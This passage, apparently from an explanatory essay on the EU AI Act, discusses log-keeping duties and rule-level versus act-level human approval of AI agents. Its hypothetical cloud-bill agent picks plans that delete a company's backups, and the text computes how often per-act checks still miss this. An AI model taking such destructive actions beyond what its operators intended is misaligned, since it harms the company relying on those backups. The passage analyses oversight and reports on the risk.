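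An amending law postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts.

The cloud-bill agent would probably not count as high-risk, though an agent that sampled and ranked shortlists of job applicants would. Even for a high-risk agent, the Act doesn't expressly require logs to include the options the agent rejected or the random seeds. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since a company might not discover that its backups are gone until it needs them.

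The Act allows two kinds of human approval. A manager who approves the savings rule endorses a standard for choosing among plans, and so shares responsibility for what that standard predictably selects. To approve the rule properly, the manager needs to see which plans it selects from realistic lists and how often. The approval should also name the version of the generator and the largest n it covers. If the operator later raises n above that limit, the manager has not approved the extra risk.

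A technician who approves a single plan endorses only that act. She should preferably see the best alternatives and what the plan would destroy. If she approves the plan only because it has the highest score, her approval adds nothing to the manager's approval of the rule.

Checking each act is also a poor remedy for a bad rule. Suppose the technician stops 19 of every 20 deletions. The chance of losing the backups on a given night falls from 14.9 percent to about 0.7 percent, but the chance of losing them at least once in a year of nightly runs is still about 93 percent.
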